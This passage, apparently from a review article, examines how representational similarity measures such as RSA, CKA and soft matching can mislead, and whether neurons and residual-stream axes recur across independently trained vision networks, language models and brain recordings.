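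The researchers chose the ten positions so that the distances between them correlated at more than 0.9 with the distances between classes in the first network. On images with the pixel, the RSA score between the networks was then close to the score for two ordinarily trained networks. The score was much lower when the distances between positions were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the class distances. On images without the pixel, the score was low in every case.

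The manipulation also worked on brain data. Dujmović and colleagues added a small white patch to images that macaques had seen, varying its position across images to mirror the representational geometry of the monkeys' inferotemporal cortex. A network that relied only on the patch then matched the cortex as well as a network trained on natural photographs did.

With human data, they didn't need the brain's geometry to place the pixel. They put the pixels for related categories, such as human and animal faces, close together, and the score again equalled that of an ordinary network. Natural images could produce the same effect, because related categories often resemble each other in shape, colour and texture at once. But the experiments don't show that such confounds explain any published result.

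Cross-validation may not remove such a confound, because the whole dataset can contain it. Dujmović and colleagues recommend using more varied images, running experiments that change one feature at a time, and choosing images on which candidate models make different predictions. Matching measures need the same precautions, because if a unit in one network responds to the shape of planes and a unit in the other responds to the pixel added to plane images, their tuning curves will be the same on the modified images.

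### Symmetries that make equivalent codes look different

Symmetries in the stimuli can cause the opposite error. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) starts with four neurons that encode an angle. Their preferred angles are 90 degrees apart, and each neuron responds to the half of the circle around its preferred angle. Shifting all four preferred angles by the same amount loses no information, because a linear readout with adjusted weights can still recover the encoded angle exactly.

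The geometry changes, however. Suppose the neurons prefer 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and the test stimuli are the same four angles. Each neuron then responds to one stimulus, and the responses to any two stimuli are equally far apart. If the preferred angles shift by 45 degrees, each stimulus drives two neurons equally, and the responses to neighbouring stimuli are closer together than the responses to opposite ones. On these four stimuli, linear CKA between the two codes is 0.82. One-to-one matching gives a lower score of 0.58, because it has to pair each neuron that responds to one stimulus with a neuron that responds to two.

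The same thing happens in networks that learn from images. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, on 180 rotated versions of a handwritten Japanese character. The neurons came to prefer evenly spaced rotations, but the rotation at which the sequence started varied between networks. This offset had no clear relation to how well a network reproduced the images (r = 0.03), but CKA between two networks fell as the difference between their offsets grew (r = −0.91).

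More neurons usually make the effect smaller. In the circle example, the similarity between two neighbouring stimuli can vary by 0.5 with four neurons, by about 0.10 with eight, and by about 0.025 with 16. But training can reduce the number of neurons that matter. When the researchers penalised activity in a network of 15 neurons, only four stayed active.

No general remedy exists, because a measure can ignore a symmetry only if the researcher knows what the symmetry is. The correction that Cui and colleagues (2022) proposed for similarity inherited from the stimuli doesn't in general remove the effect. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth don't think the effect is always a flaw. A researcher who wants to know whether each neuron responds to one stimulus or to several would want the score to change.

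### Large shifts and small samples in CKA

In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (2023), Davari, Horoi and colleagues found that they could often change a CKA score easily without substantially changing what the models did. According to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), one weakness of CKA is its sensitivity to subset translations, which move some of the stimulus points together in one direction.

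An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a population has ten uncorrelated units with a variance of 1, and an eleventh unit that is silent. The eleventh unit then starts responding with strength c to half the stimuli, in a way that is uncorrelated with the other units. Its variance is now $c^2/4$, and linear CKA between the old and new representations is

$$\sqrt{\frac{10}{10+c^4/16}}.$$

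With c = 6, the CKA score is 0.33. If the next layer's weights on the eleventh unit are zero, the network's output hasn't changed. A matching measure would be much less affected, since ten of the eleven units still match perfectly. An extreme outlier can have a similar effect on CKA. If the eleventh unit responds to only one stimulus in 1,000, but with a strength of 100, the score is about 0.30.

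Davari and colleagues call for caution in using measures such as CKA. A researcher can recompute the score without outliers or without the largest principal components and see whether the conclusion changes.

CKA can also be too high when there are few stimuli. For two unrelated populations, each with N independent units of equal variance, the expected score with M stimuli is roughly

$$\frac{N}{N+M}.$$

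With 1,000 units and 100 stimuli, standard CKA gives unrelated data a score of about 0.91. This bias is a particular problem for fMRI, which records many voxels but allows relatively few stimuli. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* recommends a debiased version of CKA, which runs from −1 to 1 and averages about zero for unrelated data. With plenty of stimuli, debiasing would hardly change the score in the eleven-unit example, because the shift there is a real property of the responses.

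Such corrections can change a study's conclusions. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) re-examines the claim that models' representations converge as the models grow. After calibrating the scores, it finds that the evidence for convergence depends on whether a measure compares the overall arrangement of stimuli or only which stimuli are close neighbours.

### Extra units and soft matching

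To test how extra units affect soft matching, Kapoor and colleagues simulated a reference population of 100 units and two candidate models. Model A had counterparts of all 100 units, plus 60 units of pure noise. Model B had 100 units, only 80 of which had counterparts in the reference population. They counted A as the right answer because it shares more of the reference population's signal.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
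|---|---|---|
| Soft matching | 0.339 | 0.415 |
| Partial soft matching | 0.715 | 0.645 |

Soft matching chose B because the method has to use every unit. Even if the counterparts were exact copies, they would make up 62.5% of A's units and 80% of B's, so B would still score higher. Linear CKA would also favor B, but only slightly, giving 0.79 for A and 0.80 for B if the units were uncorrelated and equally strong. Whether preferring B is a mistake depends on the question, since B does have a larger proportion of units in common with the reference.

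Partial soft matching gave the intended answer in this simulation, but its score wouldn't always do so. If the matching units were exact copies, the method could leave out every unit that didn't match, and both models would have an average correlation of 1. The researcher would then have to count the matched reference units, 100 for A and 80 for B.

Kapoor and colleagues also tested whether partial matching can identify the units that have no good counterpart. They compared two ResNet-18 networks trained from different starting weights. They built a reference ranking by repeatedly deleting the unit whose removal most improved the soft-matching score, recalculating the score for every remaining unit at each step. Removing the units that partial matching had left out improved the score almost as much as following this ranking. A simpler method, which ranked units by their correlations under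 an ordinary soft-matching plan, did poorly because it often removed units that the match depended on.

The results were similar for fMRI voxels in six parts of the early visual cortex, recorded from two people looking at the same photographs. The voxels that partial matching discarded tended to be unreliable, responding differently when the same photograph appeared again. Partial matching finds a chosen share of badly matched units in one calculation, while a brute-force search takes longer by a factor that grows with the number of units.

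As a further check on the ResNet-18 networks, the researchers generated the images that excited individual units most strongly. These images were nearly identical for well-matched units and different for poorly matched ones. Randomly rotating one network lowered the match even among the best-matched units, so the effect of rotation didn't come only from the poorly matched units.

Kapoor and colleagues used anatomy as another known answer. They pooled voxels from two visual areas in each person and checked how often the matching paired voxels from the same area. Partial matching was more precise than soft matching for all 15 pairs of areas, by 0.2 to 13.8 percentage points. For the pair with the largest gain, it kept only 42% of the voxels. Discarding unreliable voxels before soft matching, at the stricter of two thresholds, gave higher precision than partial matching for eight of the 15 pairs.

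### Does better separation mean a better measure?

Some studies use a system's origin as the known answer. In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues compared 35 vision models, all trained on the same ImageNet photographs. They grouped the models into families by architecture and training method, and asked how well each measure separated the families. Their statistic, d′, is the difference between the average similarity within families and between families, divided by the typical spread of the scores:

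$$d'=\frac{\mu_{\text{within}}-\mu_{\text{between}}}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\sigma^2_{\text{within}}+\sigma^2_{\text{between}})}}$$

| Measure | d′ for model families |
|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 2.96 |
| Linear regression | 2.09 |
| Two variants of CCA | 1.55 and 1.02 |

The results were similar for fMRI responses from four people to 1,000 photographs. In this test, a measure should score pairs of the same brain region in different people higher than pairs of different regions. RSA, CKA and soft matching again separated the two kinds of pairs better than linear regression did.

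Combining the similarity tables from all the measures raised d′ for the model families to 12.42. Some of that increase may come from the combination method, which strengthens links between systems that share neighbours.

The strictness of the measures explains part of their ranking. Among those that fit a mapping between units, separation falls as the mapping becomes more flexible, from soft matching to Procrustes to linear regression. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that two representations can appear distinct when only linear maps are allowed but equivalent when nonlinear maps are allowed too.

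A stricter measure doesn't always separate families better. A measure that gave zero to every pair of non-identical models would be extremely strict, but its d′ would be useless because all families would look equally different. RSA and CKA also separated the families slightly better than soft matching, even though they are much less sensitive to rotation.

A measure may also separate model families by a difference that has little effect on what the models do. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni and colleagues, 2024) compared the representations and behaviour of 19 vision models on 20 image datasets. Soft matching best separated convolutional networks from transformers, with a d′ of 1.61. The models' behaviour barely distinguished these architectures, and the best behavioural measure had a d′ of only 0.61.

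Behavioural measures were much better at separating trained networks from untrained ones, each with a d′ of at least 1.68. Procrustes distance reached a d′ of 3.73, while linear regression and CCA reached only 0.55 and 0.57. Bo and colleagues also checked whether models with similar representations behaved alike. The correlation between representational and behavioural similarity was 0.70 for Procrustes, 0.66 for CKA, 0.53 for RSA, 0.30 for linear regression and 0.22 for CCA.

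These results favour geometry for predicting behaviour as Bo and colleagues defined it. They trained a linear classifier on each model's responses and compared the classifiers' answers. Such a classifier can undo a rotation, so its answers need not depend on which axes a model uses. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that another readout, such as one that relies on only a few units, could give different results and make individual units crucial.

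*A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) notes that there is no external criterion for a good similarity score, so researchers can only test measures against controls within the comparison. A measure's success at separating architectures is weak evidence that it can predict a linear classifier's answers, and vice versa.

### Important features with little variance

Both geometry and matching can miss a feature that a network depends on if the feature accounts for little of the variance in the network's activity. *Representation Biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes small networks that learned two yes-or-no tasks from 32 binary inputs. The easy task was to report the value of one input, and the hard task was to decide whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks did both perfectly on new data, but in the last hidden layer the easy feature explained more than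 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%.

This imbalance made RSA's results misleading. Networks trained on both tasks looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one, and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard task didn't look very similar even to each other. In another experiment, networks that had learned several hard tasks were less similar to each other than to networks that had learned easy tasks from the same inputs.

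One cause is that networks tend to learn easy features first, and features learned earlier take up more of the variance. Training on the hard task first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Another cause is that networks can compute a hard feature in several ways, which produce different patterns of activity, so two networks can give the same answers while representing the feature differently.

*Grounding representation similarity through statistical testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) tested CKA, CCA and Procrustes against changes that affect a network's function, such as deleting principal components. Suppose a population has two uncorrelated features, with variances of 10 and 1, and a researcher deletes the weaker one. Linear CKA between the original and altered populations falls only from 1 to 0.995. Procrustes distance rises from 0 to 0.31, on a scale with a maximum of about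 1.41, which makes the deletion easier to detect.

The effect on matching depends on how the units share the features. If each feature has its own unit, one of the two units stops responding and loses its match. If both units carry the features in the same proportions, each still has a correlation of 0.95 with its original. Lampinen and colleagues' networks were closer to the second case. Most units responded to the easy feature, which usually explained more of the activity even in units that also carried the hard one.

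The problem also affects the *noise ceiling*, the highest score researchers expect a model of the brain to reach. They often estimate it from how well one person's brain activity predicts another's. But as Lampinen and colleagues point out, two people may represent an important feature in incompatible ways. A model could then reach the ceiling without computing that feature.

CCA would give weak features more weight but also amplify noise. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that researchers need to look beyond the strongest signals.

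### Which differences the measures detect

In this table, "geometry" means RSA, linear CKA and Procrustes distance, and "matching" means one-to-one and soft matching by correlation, unless the entry names a particular measure.

| Difference between the two systems | Does geometry detect it? | Does matching detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| One population is a rotated copy of the other | No, apart from RSA with correlation distance | Yes, for most rotations |
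| The tuning curves are the same, but some units respond more strongly | Yes | No |
| The networks use different features that coincide in every test image | No, if the features produce the same distances | No, if the features produce the same tuning curves |
| All preferred angles have turned by the same amount | Yes, if there are few neurons | Yes, if there are few neurons |
| One unit has gained a large response that the next layer ignores | Yes, often strongly | Only in that unit |
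| One system has many extra noise units | Yes | Soft matching does; partial matching can leave them out |
| One network is trained and the other is not | Yes, very clearly with Procrustes | Less clearly than geometry |
| One network is convolutional and the other is a transformer | Yes | Yes, with soft matching |
| One system lacks a weak but important feature | CKA hardly does; Procrustes does to some extent | Mainly if the feature has its own units |

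## Whether single units recur across independently trained networks

In 2015, Li and colleagues made the first systematic search for matching units in separately trained networks. Their four image classifiers, all variants of AlexNet, reached nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, from 58.65% to 58.84%. The researchers wanted to know whether the networks had done so by learning the same units.

For each channel in the first network, they found the channel in the same layer of the second that correlated with it most strongly across the ImageNet validation images. In the first layer, these correlations ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3. Good partners were rarer in deeper layers:

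| Convolutional layer | Channels | Share with no partner above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

The best-matched channels responded most strongly to nearly identical kinds of image patch. Most also kept the same match when the matching had to be one-to-one.

### Why a unit may have no partner

A channel may lack a partner because the other network never learned its feature or because that network spreads the feature over several channels. To separate these cases, Li and colleagues predicted each channel from a weighted sum of the other network's channels, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. In the first layer, a moderate penalty raised the average error only from 0.170 to 0.172, while a penalty ten times as strong raised it to 0.484. With penalties that balanced simplicity against accuracy, predicting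 one channel took an average of 4.7 channels in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. In one case, four channels in one network and three in the other all responded to green objects.

Li and colleagues concluded that small groups of channels cover the same features in different networks, but divide them differently among the channels in each group. The networks' channels are therefore related much less arbitrarily than they would be by a random rotation of the whole layer, which would make each channel depend on nearly all the channels in the other network. In the third, fourth and fifth layers, even sums of all the channels in one network predicted the other's channels poorly. The researchers couldn't tell whether the networks had learned different features there or the fitting had failed.

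*Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025), a later study of image networks, suggests that many features really are missing from other networks. It compared principal components, so the orientation of the units' axes made no difference. Chen and Bonner trained 20 copies of ResNet-18 from different starting weights and used regression to predict each component of one network from the activity of another. Most of the 36,596 components scored near 0, and a small subset scored near 1. The pattern was the same for 19 networks of different designs and for nine networks trained on different tasks. However, Chen and Bonner expect the shared components to be among those with the highest variance, so the unshared ones may make up a much smaller share of the activity than of the components.

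Units that match well across networks can still differ in average activity, which correlation does not measure. In the second layer of Li and colleagues' networks, a channel that responded to horizontal lines had an average activity of 121.8 in one network, while similar channels in two others averaged about 27.

Li and colleagues didn't compare their matches with matches to a rotated network, so some of the correlations may reflect shared geometry rather than shared axes.

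### The rotation test

Khosla and Williams designed their rotation test to make this comparison. They draw a random rotation matrix Q, with every rotation equally likely and reflections excluded. They then move gradually from the native basis to the rotated one using fractional powers of Q:

$$Q^\alpha=\exp(\alpha\log Q),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1 .$$

Here exp and log are the matrix exponential and logarithm. A rotation in many dimensions divides the space into separate planes and turns each plane by its own angle. The matrix $Q^\alpha$ turns each plane by the fraction α of that angle, so if Q turns a plane by 90 degrees, $Q^{0.5}$ turns it by 45.

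Khosla and Williams compute the soft-matching correlation between $XQ^\alpha$ and Y at each value of α. If the correlation falls steadily as α rises, that is evidence that the two networks share axes.

The steepest fall would occur if Y were an exact copy of X. Suppose X has many uncorrelated units with equal variance. The angles φ of a random rotation are then spread almost evenly between −180 and 180 degrees, and the average correlation between a unit and its own rotated version is

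$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\cos(\alpha\varphi)\,d\varphi=\frac{\sin(\pi\alpha)}{\pi\alpha}.$$

This is 0.98 at α = 0.1, 0.64 at α = 0.5 and 0 at α = 1, so a small rotation lowers it only slightly. The matching score stays above zero because the search can find new partners after the original ones are lost.

Khosla and Williams first compared copies of the image classifier ResNet20, trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. The match fell steadily with rotation in both early and late layers. It also fell with rotation between ResNet20 and VGG16, which has a different design, and between networks trained on CIFAR-10 and networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. The shared axes therefore don't depend on the networks having the same design or labels, though both datasets consist of small photographs of objects.

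These results show that the native axes match better than random ones, but Khosla and Williams didn't test how much better the best possible rotation would match. Their results are therefore compatible with Brown and colleagues' conclusion that networks "do not converge to a unique basis".

The test also covered only a few networks. In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) criticise research on convergence for typically examining a handful of models on one dataset, with one measure, and only after training. Their study covers dozens of vision models and thousands of pairs of layers, and it includes the negative result for vision transformers that Yamins and Nayebi attribute to the lack of a nonlinear function applied to each unit of the residual stream.

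### Recurring neurons in GPT-2

In a transformer, the feed-forward neurons do have such a function, so matching units are more likely to be found among them. Gurnee and colleagues made matches easier to find by comparing models with the same design and training data that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted the neurons with an excess correlation above 0.5, where excess correlation is the correlation with the best match minus the correlation with the best match in a rotated copy.

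In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed. The share was almost the same in Pythia-160M, another small language model, but 4.16% in GPT2-small. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have a smaller share of recurring neurons, but testing this would require training more large models.

A recurring neuron with a close match in one of the other four models usually had a fairly close match in all of them. On average, its correlation with its best match was only 0.105 higher in the most similar model than in the least similar. The matches also tended to be at similar depths.

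The number of recurring neurons is larger than the number of distinct tuning curves that recur. Many of the neurons were near-duplicates, including 105 that responded to the marker at the beginning of a text. The matching procedure allowed several neurons to share the same best partner, so a group of near-duplicates could match a single neuron in another model.

This low number of matches is hard to reconcile with a strong reading of Yamins and Nayebi's theorem. If the theorem's conditions held exactly, finding counterparts for so few units would mean a much narrower layer could do the same job. More likely, the models aren't aligned closely enough for the theorem to apply. The count may also be somewhat too low, because signed correlation misses counterparts that respond in opposite directions.

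The count also depends on the threshold. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the analysis on five GPT-2 Small models at three points in training:

| Training steps | Share of neurons above 0.4 | Share above 0.5 | Share above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

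These shares aren't directly comparable with those of Gurnee and colleagues, who averaged each neuron's excess correlation over four other models. Nandan and colleagues compared the models one pair at a time.

At every threshold, most of the recurring neurons had appeared by the first checkpoint, a quarter of the way through training. More than 80% of the neurons that met the threshold at one checkpoint still met it at a later one, and more than 90% did in the last two layers. This stability makes it unlikely that the matches are temporary coincidences.

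### Residual dimensions in 12 language models

De Varda and colleagues applied the rotation test to the residual stream, where Yamins and Nayebi's theory gives no reason to expect matching axes. They tested 12 models from six families, with between 124 million and 3 billion parameters. Three were Mamba models, which have a different architecture from transformers.

Each model processed 627 English sentences. The researchers averaged its residual stream over the tokens of each sentence, so each tuning curve had 627 numbers. For every unit in the target system, they chose the model dimension with the highest absolute correlation on 60% of the sentences. They scored that pair on a separate 20% and averaged the results over ten random rotations.

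The study compared a reference model, Pythia-160M, with the 11 other models and with a second Pythia-160M trained from a different random seed. The average correlation was 0.27 in the native basis and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The average difference was 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027), and the difference was positive in all 12 pairs. The two Pythia models had the highest correlation of any pair, 0.30, but rotation lowered it by about the same amount as in the other pairs. Sharing a design therefore made the models more alike without making their axes noticeably more privileged.

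The same procedure works with other targets, including the language network, a set of areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes that respond to language. De Varda and colleagues used existing fMRI recordings from nine people who had read the sentences in one or both of two experiments. They selected each person's most reliable language voxels, matched each voxel with a single model dimension, and tested the match on held-out passages.

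The third kind of target was a feature with a known meaning. Three tests used pairs of items, one acceptable and one not:

- endings of invented words
- grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, covering 12 areas of grammar
- statements about categories, such as whether caterpillars are insects or gems

Two more used people's ratings of 13,372 words, for six senses and for three aspects of emotion. The native axes did better on average for every target:

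| Target | Native minus rotated correlation | Models with a positive difference |
|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 0.021 | 12 of 12 pairs |
| Brain, 384 sentences | 0.011 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain, 243 sentences | 0.019 | 12 of 12 |
| Endings of invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
| Grammar | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
| Categories | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
| Sensory ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

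The brain correlations were low even before rotation, and fell after it from 0.065 to 0.054 in the first experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the second. Noise is part of the reason, since the selected voxels' responses to the same sentences in two sessions correlated at only 0.089 and 0.131. But most participants had three sessions, and by the standard formula for the reliability of an average, a perfect prediction of the averaged responses could reach a correlation of roughly 0.48 in the first experiment and 0.56 in the second. Noise alone therefore doesn't explain why the best single dimension predicts so little.

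The difference was positive on average in all 12 areas of grammar, though statistically significant in only eight. It tended to be larger for word forms and agreement than for purely structural rules.

### The best possible axes

De Varda and colleagues also estimated how well the axes could match if they were rotated. Starting from the native basis, they used gradient descent to find a rotation that increased the match, then scored it on held-out data. The learned rotation matched better than the native axes for every model and every target. A better rotation may exist, because gradient descent can stop at a local optimum.

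For the brain data, they reported all three scores using every language voxel, including the unreliable ones:

| Experiment | Random axes | Native axes | Learned rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 384 sentences | 0.037 | 0.044 | 0.057 |
| 243 sentences | 0.036 | 0.047 | 0.067 |

In both experiments, the native axes were about a third of the way from random axes to the learned rotation. The remaining gap was larger for the other models and for the linguistic features. De Varda and colleagues therefore call the native axes "partially canonical". In the vision networks that Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues studied, the native axes came much closer to the best rotation.

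On the feature tests, the learned rotation reached average correlations of 0.59 to 0.78. These tests set a demanding standard for single axes. Each feature needs only one axis, so the rotation can turn that axis towards the direction that best predicts the feature, much as a linear readout would. One rotation did about as well on all 16 tests as separate rotations did, but the tests contain only 23 labels and ratings, while even the smallest models have 768 dimensions. The result shows that the features lie along directions that can serve as axes together, but not that the rest of the representation has a natural set of axes.

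De Varda and colleagues did find another advantage of the native axes when they fitted linear readouts of the features from all the dimensions. In every model, the readout weights were more concentrated in the native basis than after random rotations, as measured by kurtosis, which is high when a few weights are much larger than the rest. The researchers suggest that this could reduce interference between features, but they didn't test it. They also fitted the readouts themselves, so the result doesn't establish that the model's own later layers rely on the same few dimensions.

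### Growth during training

To find out when the axes become privileged, de Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models that differed in random seed and training data order. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and 29 checkpoints. Before training, native axes beat random ones by an average of 0.003, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. By the end of training, the difference was 0.014 (95% confidence interval 0.010 to 0.018), and it had grown in all five sizes. Most of the growth came after about step 30,000 of 143,000.

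In the four larger sizes, the overall match peaked between steps 500 and 2,000, then fell and only partly recovered. RSA between the two largest pairs rose throughout training. For part of training, then, the models' geometries became more alike while their individual dimensions became less alike, even though the advantage of native over random axes was slowly growing.

The advantage is close to zero at the start of training, so the models' design can explain little of it. De Varda and colleagues suggest that the optimiser Adam may be responsible, because it adjusts each weight separately. If a residual dimension gets most of its input from a few feed-forward neurons, it may also take on their tuning, and some of those neurons recur in other models.

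### How much a gap of 0.02 can support

The gap between native and random axes is consistent enough to reject the hypothesis that the residual axes are completely arbitrary. But 12 positive results out of 12 are weaker evidence here than they would be from independent experiments, because all 12 pairs include Pythia-160M, the four GPT-2 models belong to one family, and so do the three Mamba models. A peculiarity of Pythia-160M is still an unlikely explanation, since the brain and feature results don't depend on it and the training study found the effect in other sizes.

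The gap is also small. A random rotation lowers the correlation between models from 0.27 to 0.25, which preserves about 92% of the match. The shared variance falls from roughly 7% to 6%. Most of the unit-by-unit similarity that de Varda and colleagues measured therefore comes from shared geometry and would appear whichever axes they had used.

An average match score also can't show how many units account for it. Suppose 97% of the dimensions in a model have arbitrary axes and match other models at 0.25, while the remaining 3% have near-perfect partners and match at 0.90. The overall average would be 0.27, the same as if every dimension matched slightly better than a random one. De Varda and colleagues' averages are consistent with both cases. In the first, a researcher could look for the recurring 3% and study them one by one, but in the second, no single dimension would be a reliable guide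 to another model.

An above-chance result therefore supports a claim about the axes as a set, but a dimension picked at random from one model may have no recognisable counterpart in another. The evidence for individual counterparts is stronger for feed-forward neurons. Gurnee and colleagues identified particular neurons that recur, though these make up only a few per cent of the total.

### Other possible causes of the gap

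A few extreme tokens could create matching axes on their own. De Varda and colleagues found that in most models the first token, and sometimes a final punctuation mark or special token, had activity orders of magnitude larger than the rest. If this activity lies mainly along a few dimensions, averaging over a sentence makes those dimensions track sentence length. For example, an extreme value of 1,000 adds 100 to the average of a 10-token sentence but only 50 to that of a 20-token one. Such dimensions would match almost perfectly between models, and rotation would spread them over all the axes. De Varda and colleagues excluded these tokens because they inflated the results, and a gap of 0.021 remained.

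Using signed instead of absolute correlation had less effect. Every conclusion held, except that the advantage in the second brain experiment became marginal. De Varda and colleagues trace this to the late layers of the largest GPT-2 model, where all the dimensions share a strong signal with the same sign. Rotation makes that signal positive in some dimensions and negative in others, so the rotated axes can match voxels of either sign, while the native axes can't.

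Differences in variance between units could also make rotation look more harmful than it is. Suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated units, one with a variance of 100 and the others with a variance of 1. If a rotation spreads the high-variance unit evenly across the new units, it contributes about half the variance of each. A target that depends only on the low-variance units will then have a correlation about 30% lower with a typical new unit than with a typical old one. The high-variance unit would cause this drop even if the axes of the other units were completely arbitrary.

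De Varda and colleagues gave every dimension the same variance, which prevents this if they did so before rotating. The concern is also relevant to image networks, where Li and colleagues found that the average activity of channels in the same layer could differ by a factor of ten or a hundred.

Rotation also lowers the match for neurons that fire rarely because it changes the distribution of activity. Gurnee and colleagues found that recurring neurons are usually inactive and occasionally respond very strongly, while other neurons have a roughly normal distribution of activity. A rotated unit mixes thousands of neurons, so its activity also tends to be roughly normal. A neuron that is on for one token in 1,000 and off for the rest can't correlate at more than about 0.11 with a normally distributed unit, even if that unit is highest on exactly those tokens. The rotated baseline for such a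 neuron will therefore be low whatever the neuron responds to.

This can't explain away the recurring neurons, because an excess correlation above 0.5 normally requires a correlation above 0.5 with a real neuron in another model. But it does make the threshold easier to pass for neurons that fire rarely. For example, a rarely firing neuron with a match of 0.60 and a baseline of 0.05 counts as recurring, while a frequently firing one with a match of 0.80 and a baseline of 0.40 doesn't.

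The choice of stimuli also matters. Chen and Bonner found that even untrained networks share some components, because natural images produce regular patterns in any stack of random filters. De Varda and colleagues used sentences from passages of three or four sentences on one topic. When comparing models, they split the data by sentence rather than by passage, so sentences from the same passage could be in both the training and test sets. This may have raised the scores for both native and rotated axes, but it is unlikely to have produced the gap between them, because the same sentences gave almost no gap in untrained models.

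A narrow set of stimuli can also hide matches. De Varda and colleagues used 627 short English sentences, whereas Gurnee and colleagues used 100 million tokens of varied text. If two models each had a dimension that responded mainly to computer code, de Varda and colleagues' test would probably not have paired them.

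## Experiments that rotate, retrain or remove units

A rotation test can show that two trained networks share axes, but not whether either network depends on those axes or what produced them. To find out, researchers have changed the axes, or a suspected cause of them, and observed the result.

### Rotating a layer and retraining the rest

Brown and colleagues started with a small convolutional network that classified 92% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. They multiplied the first layer's responses by a random orthogonal matrix before applying the nonlinear function, froze that layer, and retrained all the later layers on the same images. Then they rotated the second layer, froze the first two, retrained the rest, and continued this way through the network.

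In a linear network, the next layer could have undone each rotation, but retraining couldn't repair the damage in this one. The error grew as the researchers rotated more layers, and it was about as high as when they gave the same layers random weights and never trained them. Rotating and freezing just one layer also hurt performance, especially deep in the network.

Rotating the layer changed only how its learned directions line up with the axes, and CKA between the original and rotated layers is 1 before the nonlinear function. Yet the rotation removed most of the trained layer's advantage over random weights.

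In the model of Guth and colleagues, each neuron's incoming weights are drawn at random from a shared distribution. If that distribution were normal and centred on zero, the rotated weights would be as likely as the originals, and rotation should do little harm to a wide network. The damage from rotation suggests that the weights in this network follow some other distribution.

Because the rotated layers stayed frozen, the experiment tests whether later layers can use arbitrary axes. It doesn't test whether a rotated layer could have recovered if it had been trained too, or whether a small rotation would have done much harm.

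### Trained networks match less well than untrained ones

Brown and colleagues also asked whether networks with different starting weights learn the same axes. They trained pairs of ResNet20 networks on CIFAR-10, at widths up to 32 times the standard one, and found the best one-to-one matching between their neurons. The correlation between matched neurons, averaged across all layers, stayed far below 1 and hardly changed with width.

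This fits Guth and colleagues' argument that one-to-one matches improve very slowly with width when neurons vary in many dimensions. By their formula, making a layer 32 times as wide shortens the typical distance between neighbouring neurons by only about 7% when neurons vary in 50 dimensions.

Averaging the weights of two networks is a weak test of whether their individual neurons match, because wide networks seem to tolerate noise in their weights. Earlier studies reordered one network's neurons to fit another's before averaging, and found that the averaged network lost less than 2% in accuracy if the networks were wide enough. This suggested that wide networks might be nearly reordered copies of each other. But Brown and colleagues found that averaging also worked better in wide networks than in narrow ones without any reordering, and even when one of the two networks was random.

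Surprisingly, training made individual neurons less alike between networks at all but the narrowest widths. Two untrained networks, with random weights, matched each other better than two trained networks did.

Together, the experiments imply that only some sets of axes work for a network, but no particular set is required, since different training runs reach different sets that work about equally well.

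The early layers seem to influence which set a network reaches. Brown and colleagues copied the first blocks of one trained network into another, froze them, and trained the remaining layers from new random weights. Sharing two blocks was enough to significantly raise the match in the later layers, in both a convolutional network and a vision transformer. The researchers had suspected that the residual stream carries the early axes forward, but removing the nonlinear function that acts on the stream in ResNet20 made little difference, so the effect doesn't require a purely linear stream.

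### Why rotation tests can still be positive

Khosla and Williams found that rotation lowers the match between trained copies of ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, the same design and images that Brown and colleagues used. The two results are compatible because they compare the same kind of match with different baselines. These invented scores show how both can hold:

| | Native axes | Randomly rotated axes |
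|---|---|---|
| Two untrained networks | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Two trained networks | 0.30 | 0.20 |

A rotation test compares the two numbers in the bottom row and shows that the trained networks share axes to some extent. Brown and colleagues compare the numbers in the left-hand column and find that training lowered the match.

Untrained networks may match well because their responses are simple. If random filters mostly respond to a few properties of an image, such as brightness and contrast, any neuron is likely to have a close counterpart. Training adds more specialised responses, which are harder to match. De Varda and colleagues also found that the overall match between language models fell during part of training.

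The top row also matters because ReLU outputs are never negative, so rotation may lower the match even between untrained networks. To show that training creates shared axes, researchers need to find that rotation lowers the match more after training than before it, as de Varda and colleagues found for the residual stream.

### Training networks towards or away from given axes

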